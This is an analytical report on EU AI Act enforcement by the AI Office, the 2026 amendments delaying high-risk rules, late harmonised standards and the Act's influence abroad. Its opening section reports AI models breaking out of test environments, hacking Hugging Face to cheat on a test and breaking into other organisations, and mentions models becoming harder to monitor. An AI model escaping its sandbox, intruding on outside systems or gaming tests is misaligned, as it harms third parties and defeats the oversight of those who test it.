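Two incidents shortly before the powers took effect made the first months of enforcement more urgent. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models did this to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing.

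Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. If that is true, it may matter legally because of the duty to report serious incidents. The European Digital SME Alliance called Europe's response "silence". The Commission could not yet investigate formally, but it could still comment.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties. He had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests. Some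 requests concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency, especially where a company had not published a summary of its training data.

In October the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. It had first relied on documents the companies provided voluntarily, but found them insufficient, according to a summary of Euronews' reporting in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

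Many campaigners wanted the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called on EU leaders to ensure that the rules were fully enforced, with evaluations, withdrawals and fines where necessary. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify those claims. Rehse had made a similar argument in 2024, and the two incidents strengthened it because both became public through the companies' own disclosures.

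The Commission has responded to such criticism by saying that it prefers to begin with dialogue but is prepared to go further. An official told Soares in July that the Office would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it was ready "to take all necessary steps". Starting with questions is reasonable, because the Commission needs evidence that would stand up in court. But the letter is right that questions alone cannot establish whether the answers are true. There is no public sign that the Office has yet used its power to evaluate a model.

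On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal case or a fine against any model provider.

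Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents might still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Act partly supports this view, because the duty to reduce systemic risk also applies during development. The argument is probably stronger for a model that a company already sells in the EU than for one that has never been released.

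## Did he think the Act should be delayed, changed or copied abroad?

Gross said at Politico's AI and Tech Summit on 13 May 2025 that he wanted the Commission to make the Act easier to apply first, and to amend it only if that was not enough. Politico reported him as saying that the Commission did not "really envisage to reopen for instance fundamentally the AI Act" and that "if anything happened, it would certainly be targeted". He did not say which changes he had in mind. In the quoted remarks he neither supported nor rejected a delay.

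Fourteen months later, the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. The main reason, which Gross did not mention in those remarks, was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

### Help without changing the law

The Commission already had some ways of making compliance easier. In February 2025 it had published guidelines on two parts of the Act that began to apply that month. One set explains the banned practices with examples, such as software that reads employees' emotions at work. The other explains what counts as an AI system, and so whether the Act covers a product. A program that only follows rules written by people normally doesn't count.

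Companies that sign the AI Pact promise to prepare for the Act before the law obliges them to. They commit to drawing up a compliance strategy, identifying which of their systems are likely to be high-risk, and training their staff. More than 100 companies had signed by September 2024. They gain contact with the AI Office and some good publicity, but no legal protection.

The AI Act Service Desk opened in October 2025, five months after Gross spoke. Companies can send it questions, and its website has a tool that shows which duties probably apply to a product. The service is most useful to small firms without lawyers who specialise in the Act.

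Critics doubted that more explanation would help. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* criticizes "hundreds of pages of guidelines, codes, and templates" that bind nobody and add ambiguity. That is too harsh on the guidelines, since companies benefit from knowing how the Commission reads the law, even if a court may later disagree. The bigger problem was that the guidance came late. The Act required guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but they were still a draft on 17 June, when the law firm Arthur Cox described them in *EU AI Act* (2026).

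### Why the standards mattered

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. A hiring tool must be accurate enough for its purpose, and its provider must check the training data for bias, but the law does not set a minimum accuracy or specify which test to use. Harmonised standards are meant to fill these gaps. If a company follows one, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

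The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the standards, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. The committee's ten areas include risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only after the reference is published.

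The European Commission first requested the standards in May 2023. A year later, it told the Bundestag in a written statement that they had to be ready by the end of April 2025, but none was ready by then. In June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August, which the organisations also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

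The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. The Commission published the reference to it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, more than 17 months after the original deadline. The others were still in development that month. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

EN 18286 covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control and document its work. The small firm with the hiring tool can use the standard to show that it is well organised, but not that the tool is accurate or fair. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything."

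A company can comply without standards, but it has to choose its own methods and defend them. Without standards, some manufacturers also lose the cheaper option of assessing their own products. Product law may allow this if they follow standards, but if the product contains high-risk AI, they must also have applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, for all the AI requirements. Otherwise they need an outside certifier, and member states were late in setting up the system for approving certifiers.

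### The case for and against a pause

The best argument for a pause is that companies would otherwise have had to comply in August 2026, before the standards appeared. They would have designed their products around their own reading of the law, and might then have had to redesign them. Doing the work twice would have been harder for small companies than for large ones.

By the summer of 2025 this argument had powerful supporters. TNW's *‘Europe is not the US’* (2025) lists the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, the head of Bosch, Stefan Hartung, and CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies joined them, according to Kroet.

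Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, named the Act as an example of burdensome regulation in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, as Lazaro Cabrera (2025) recalled in *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*. A year later, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

Opponents answered that industry wanted relief from a problem it had caused. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) says that industry was "mainly responsible" for the late standards. If that is right, a pause would reward those who caused the delay. But outsiders can hardly check the claim, because much of the drafting happens out of public view. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)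 reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the drafting more open.

Groups including the European consumer organisation BEUC wrote in another letter that there was no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary, and that simplification should build on "hard-won legal protections, not dismantle them". A delay also harms individuals, since a job applicant rejected by a faulty tool in 2027 has fewer rights than they would have had under the original timetable.

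The case for a limited delay was nevertheless strong for high-risk systems, because most of the companies that needed the missing standards were not to blame for their absence. The case was much weaker for general-purpose models, although some of the calls for delay in June and July 2025 were aimed at the rules due that August. Developers of these models were waiting for a Code of Practice, which arrived just in time.

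### How the Commission came round to a delay

Thirteen days after Gross gave his careful answer, Table.Media's *Commission on the AI Act* (2025) quoted the Commission as saying that "all options are open". In early June Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission should consider postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, according to Dataconomy. On 4 July, after the company heads appealed, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause or grace period.

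That refusal held for the rules on general-purpose models, which began to apply in August. But the Commission was already considering changes to the rest of the Act. In September it asked for evidence on simplifying its digital laws and said it was considering "targeted adjustments" to the Act, according to Akin Gump's *EU AI Act on the List of the European Commission’s Digital Simplification* (2025).

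Fortune (2025) reported in November that the Commission was considering softening the Act after a backlash from large technology companies and the US government. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged concerns from industry and member states but denied giving in to US pressure. "No pressure from anywhere will impact us," he said, according to SpaceDaily. The timing alone does not prove him wrong, because the missing standards would have been a reason for delay even without American pressure.

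On 12 November Virkkunen announced "targeted amendments", according to Euronews' *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* (2025). The Commission published them a week later as part of the digital omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. It proposed that the high-risk rules apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a final deadline in case this took too long. This tied the delay to its cause, but companies would not have known the date in advance. Bertuzzi (2025) identified unclear deadlines as one of the problems in *EU AI Act delays and changes*, on the day the amendments were published.

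The Parliament and the Council replaced this mechanism with fixed dates. The final text, which the Parliament approved on 16 June 2026, entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

### What the amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
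| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks from generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

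The delay has a larger effect than the table shows, because the high-risk rules do not cover systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A company qualifies for this exemption if it has sold one unit of the same type and model before the deadline. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements, as long as its design stays largely the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives companies another 16 months to qualify for it.

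**High-risk classification.** A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. The amendments keep the list of high-risk uses but narrow the definition of a safety component. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. In a lift, for example, a system that keeps the doors from closing on someone is a safety component, but one that shortens waiting times normally is not.

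**Machinery.** For most regulated products, the Act applies directly, alongside existing product law. For others, such as cars and aircraft, its requirements apply only through their sector's law. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry association, wanted the second, more flexible approach for all regulated products. The EU granted it only for machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into machinery law by August 2028. For the remaining products, the Commission can switch off individual requirements of the Act where product law already gives at least the same protection.

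Companies also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must now support them in learning about it. Some benefits for small firms, such as simpler documentation, extend to slightly larger ones. More companies may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

The amendments also made the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems that can easily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

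The duties of general-purpose model providers stayed the same, but the Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a type of secondary legislation. It now publishes its own assessment of whether a code is adequate. This makes little practical difference, since a code never gave companies a presumption of compliance.

A change elsewhere in the Act may matter more to the small firm with the hiring tool. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. The amended text explicitly covers suppliers of AI models, and anyone who breaks this rule now risks a fine.

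### Were the changes "targeted"?

In legal content, the changes to the Act fell well short of the fundamental reopening that Gross had ruled out. The four levels of risk, the list of high-risk uses, the main requirements and the duties for general-purpose models all remained. Raposo (2026), who wanted larger changes, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and called the changes "more cosmetic than real".

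Her other complaint, that Brussels had only bought itself time, is harder to reconcile with the word "targeted". The high-risk rules were the core of the original proposal, and the EU postponed all of them, even for companies that were ready. The text also contains 43 numbered amendments to the Act. Some, such as the detailed new powers for the AI Office over AI systems, have little to do with late standards.

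Gross had said he wanted to simplify implementation first and then see whether that was enough, but events did not follow that order either. The Commission proposed its amendments barely six weeks after the service desk opened and before it had issued its guidelines on high-risk systems, so it could not yet have known how much such help would achieve. It had good reason not to wait, because a service desk could not replace the missing standards and the August 2026 deadline was close.

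The new dates are fixed, so the same problem could return. In October 2026, with little more than a year left before the first deadline, companies had only one of the standards they needed.

### An example for other countries?

On 21 May 2025, a reporter asked Gross whether the Act could become an international benchmark like the GDPR. He called the Act's approach to identifying and addressing risks a "pretty compelling" example (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act still a compelling role model for regulation*). He said other countries might take time to follow and might have different priorities and appetites for risk. He also said the EU had remained consistent amid political volatility.

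Few countries have copied the Act so far. An article from the American think tank CEPA found that Peru had passed two laws modelled on it, though analysts doubted Peru could enforce them. The article found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting something similar. Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, comes closer to Gross's hopes. It places special duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. A week after Gross spoke, Japan passed a law that promotes AI and contains no penalties.

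It was always going to be hard for the AI Act to have as much influence abroad as the GDPR. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* points out that other countries had a practical reason to match European data protection, because doing so kept data flowing between them and the EU. The AI Act doesn't offer countries that kind of benefit for adopting similar rules.

European rules can also spread without foreign legislation, when companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. This is more likely for general-purpose models than for hiring tools, because a developer documents and tests a model once and then sells access to it worldwide, whereas a company can easily make a European version of a hiring tool. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice, which is a better sign of European influence than any foreign law, although it does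 not show that they would keep every commitment outside the EU.

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Gross had allowed for such differences, so this does not refute him, but it leaves the Act without support from the country where most leading developers are based.

His remark about consistency has held up less well. Just under six months after he made it, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. A government that copied those rules today would be adopting them before the EU has applied them.
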